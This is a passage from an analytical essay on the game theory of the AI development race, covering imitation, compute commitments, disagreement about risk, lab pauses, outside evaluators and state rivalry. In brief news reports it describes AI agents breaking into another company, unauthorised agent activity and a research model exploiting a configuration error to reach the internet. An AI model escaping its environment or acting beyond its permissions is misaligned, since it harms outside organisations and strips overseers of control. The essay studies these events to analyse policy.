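But easy imitation also shrinks the leader's advantage. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety in that model depends on the ratio of its lead to enmity, so if imitation halved both, safety would stay the same. Imitation also keeps firms in the race that would otherwise give up, and each of them adds danger if a trailing firm can cause a disaster. Overall, imitation could make the race safer or more dangerous.

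A short lag also limits what a leader can achieve by stopping alone. After four months, models that anyone can modify might have caught up with it. But the followers would probably slow down too if part of their progress depends on the leader's models.

Losers may also have to keep paying. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of how its business does. That equals nearly 13 years of sales at its pace in the first half of 2026. In the basic war of attrition, a firm stops paying when it quits. A firm that still owes rent after quitting saves less by leaving, so it has reason to hold out longer, as in Bulow and Klemperer's example of firms that keep losing money until their industry agrees on a standard. The firm can recover some of the money by using the computers to serve customers or perhaps by subletting them.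 Still, these commitments could prolong a contest in which staying is dangerous.

### Safety that only slows a firm down

Safety work can slow a developer down, as is usually assumed, but some of it also helps build the product. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. But Goodfire, one of four outside groups that OpenAI brought in to assess its systems in November, analyses models during training to find bugs and to check whether they do what their developers intend. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

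Large customers might also prefer a careful supplier. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). This shows that a company known for safety can sell well, but its customers may have chosen it because they liked its models, not because of its reputation for safety.

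The evidence that accidents hurt the developer is clearer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI has also had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports.

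Even a modest private cost can matter more than an enormous shared one. In Game A, the shared harm d cancels out. If a disaster also costs the winner alone an amount f, the calculation used earlier for liability gives

x = 1 / (1 + f)

A private cost equal to a quarter of the prize lowers the chance of disaster from 100 to 80 percent, and a cost equal to the whole prize lowers it to 50 percent. Lawsuits and lost customers can therefore improve safety even if they cost the developer far less than the damage.

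This works best for accidents that happen often and leave the developer in business. A lab learns little from its sales about whether it has prevented a rare catastrophe. Relaxing the assumption therefore raises predicted safety mainly for ordinary failures.

### Harm of a known size

Most of the models also assume that the players agree about the danger, but real estimates vary widely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, reports that Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". The lower of Gan's cases, 25 percent, comes from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, and is the probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

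These differences matter because the size of the danger determines which game the players are in. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show this for two countries. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and gives less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B, which is smaller. If only one country accelerates, the other still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

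Accelerating alone therefore brings a country an expected gain of

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. When c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, neither country wants to accelerate alone, but each still does better to accelerate if its rival does, because it bears all of c either way. The countries then face a coordination problem, and racing remains an equilibrium however large c is.

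Suppose one country thinks c is 30 and the other thinks it is 10. The less worried country accelerates in any case. The other foresees this and accelerates too, so the lower estimate decides the outcome. Disagreement can therefore make a race less safe than the players' average opinion would suggest. Abraham and colleagues treat a shared assessment of the risk as a condition for cooperation. Without one, even perfect monitoring would not help these two countries.

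*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar model but argues that the danger is already large enough to make the race a coordination problem. Two players can each build a superintelligent AI or pause, and if neither builds, nothing changes. Winning and losing have equal and opposite payoffs, but with probability q the winner loses control of its AI, which is a disaster. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9. Building while the rival pauses is then worth (1 − q) − 9q, which is positive only if q is below 10 percent. Above that, a player that trusts its rival to pause will pause too.

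The essay concludes that an agreement is possible in principle, and that the difficult part is giving each side enough assurance. Its payoffs also show how much assurance each side would need. The last column of the next table applies if each AI instead carries its own independent risk, even if it arrives second.

| Chance that an AI escapes control | Needed confidence that the rival will pause, if only the winner's AI is dangerous | If both AIs are dangerous |
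|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pausing is never worthwhile | Pausing is never worthwhile |
| 12% | 81% | Pausing is always best |
| 20% | 44% | Pausing is always best |
| 50% | 11% | Pausing is always best |

Just above the threshold, a player has to be very sure that its rival will stay out of the race before staying out itself. If the second AI is dangerous too, trust is no longer a problem, because a player that joins the race adds more danger than it removes by improving its own odds of winning. The essay's author acknowledges this possibility in reply to a comment.

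The two works disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find a coordination problem when the danger is large and a prisoner's dilemma when it is small. They differ on how decision-makers weigh disaster against victory, which nobody has measured. An executive who puts the risk at 10 percent is at the threshold between the two games if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter objected that a leader might value victory far more than this ratio implies, for example in the hope that advanced AI would prevent death from ageing.

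The essay assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds, which also leaves out the money that labs make along the way. Abraham and colleagues include these earnings in a version with many rounds. Suppose that c is 30, as in the example, and that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. If the countries choose their pace once and for all, joint restraint fails when accelerating alone earns more than about 1.6 extra per round. If each can respond to cheating by accelerating forever, restraint can last even when that extra is as high as about 31.6, provided that joint racing earns no more per round than joint restraint. Repetition therefore makes restraint much easier to sustain, but only if each side can see what the other has done.

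A contest model is still useful for studying how much safety the players give up once they are racing, which a game with only two choices cannot show. It is less useful for studying whether they have to race at all.

### Rivals that cannot commit or observe each other

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in August and September 2026, which seems to contradict the idea that competition prevents any racer from slowing down. OpenAI's September pause came after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October.

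The pause fits Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which a leader may wait for safety to catch up and then continue. It fits *Racing to Ruin* less well, because a firm that stops in that model can never restart. But rivalry isn't needed to explain the pause, since a company with no competitors would also stop to repair a system that kept escaping, especially if it might be sued. The pause lasted less than a month, so OpenAI could expect to lose little ground.

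The public record doesn't show a lab pausing because its rivals had, or resuming because they had not, which would be better evidence of mutual restraint. METR studied data from inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October, a period that includes OpenAI's September pause. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This shows that Amodei called for a slower race in September while his own company was speeding up, but a comparison between years can't show whether Anthropic reacted to a pause of a few weeks.

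In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. It did promise on its own to admit independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

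In November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

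Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. For example, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know how far their rivals have advanced, but OpenAI's first assessments mostly concern alignment and safeguards. METR's study of Anthropic did measure progress, but Anthropic removed many details before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drove the acceleration could help others go faster. Information that would reassure a rival about Anthropic's pace could therefore also help that rival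 catch up. An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by reporting how fast a lab is moving without explaining what makes it fast.

The White House accord creates another channel for oversight. Basu (2026) described its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

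Labs can therefore observe more about each other than one-shot models assume, and they can make promises that would be embarrassing to break. This improves the prospects for safety, probably more by exposing poor safeguards than by slowing the race. The accord does not limit how fast labs move and, as Gan notes, sets no penalties.

### Firms and states

Most of the models treat each player as one decision-maker with one aim. Anthropic doesn't fit this assumption well. Mint reports that its seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. They could therefore choose a slower or faster pace than other shareholders wanted.

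States differ from firms in ways that affect the models' predictions. A firm has to persuade investors and lenders to keep paying, while a government can tax and borrow, so running out of money is less likely to end a race between states. States may also care more about relative power. A firm such as Anthropic can lose the lead and still sell its products, but a government may fear that a rival with superior AI will dominate it permanently.

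In the essay's model, this fear does not change the 10 percent threshold, because a player deciding whether to build alone has no rival to lose to. But the players need more trust in each other. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent and losing to a rival is five times as bad as winning is good, a player must be 71 percent sure that its rival will pause, compared with 44 percent without this fear.

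Military programmes are also likely to be harder to monitor. Anthropic can invite METR into its offices, but a military programme would reveal secrets by admitting foreign inspectors. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can agree on restraint when they recognise a common danger. But the convention is a weak precedent for verification because it has no formal system of inspections.

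Governments have reasons and tools for restraint that firms lack. A government that cares about its population counts harm that a firm's shareholders would ignore. It can also impose a common rule on all the labs in its territory, which would solve the problem between those labs even if the race with other countries continued. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country's firms follow the pace their government chooses, but the United States has so far let its labs set their own.

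States could also punish cheating by force. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals in which the United States and China would keep each other from racing by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. If both sides believed the threat, racing would become less attractive even when the danger from AI itself was too small to deter them. But an attack based on a mistaken report could start a war. Abraham and colleagues count conflict between great powers among the possible harms of racing, but their model does not include a war started by one side's attempt to enforce restraint.
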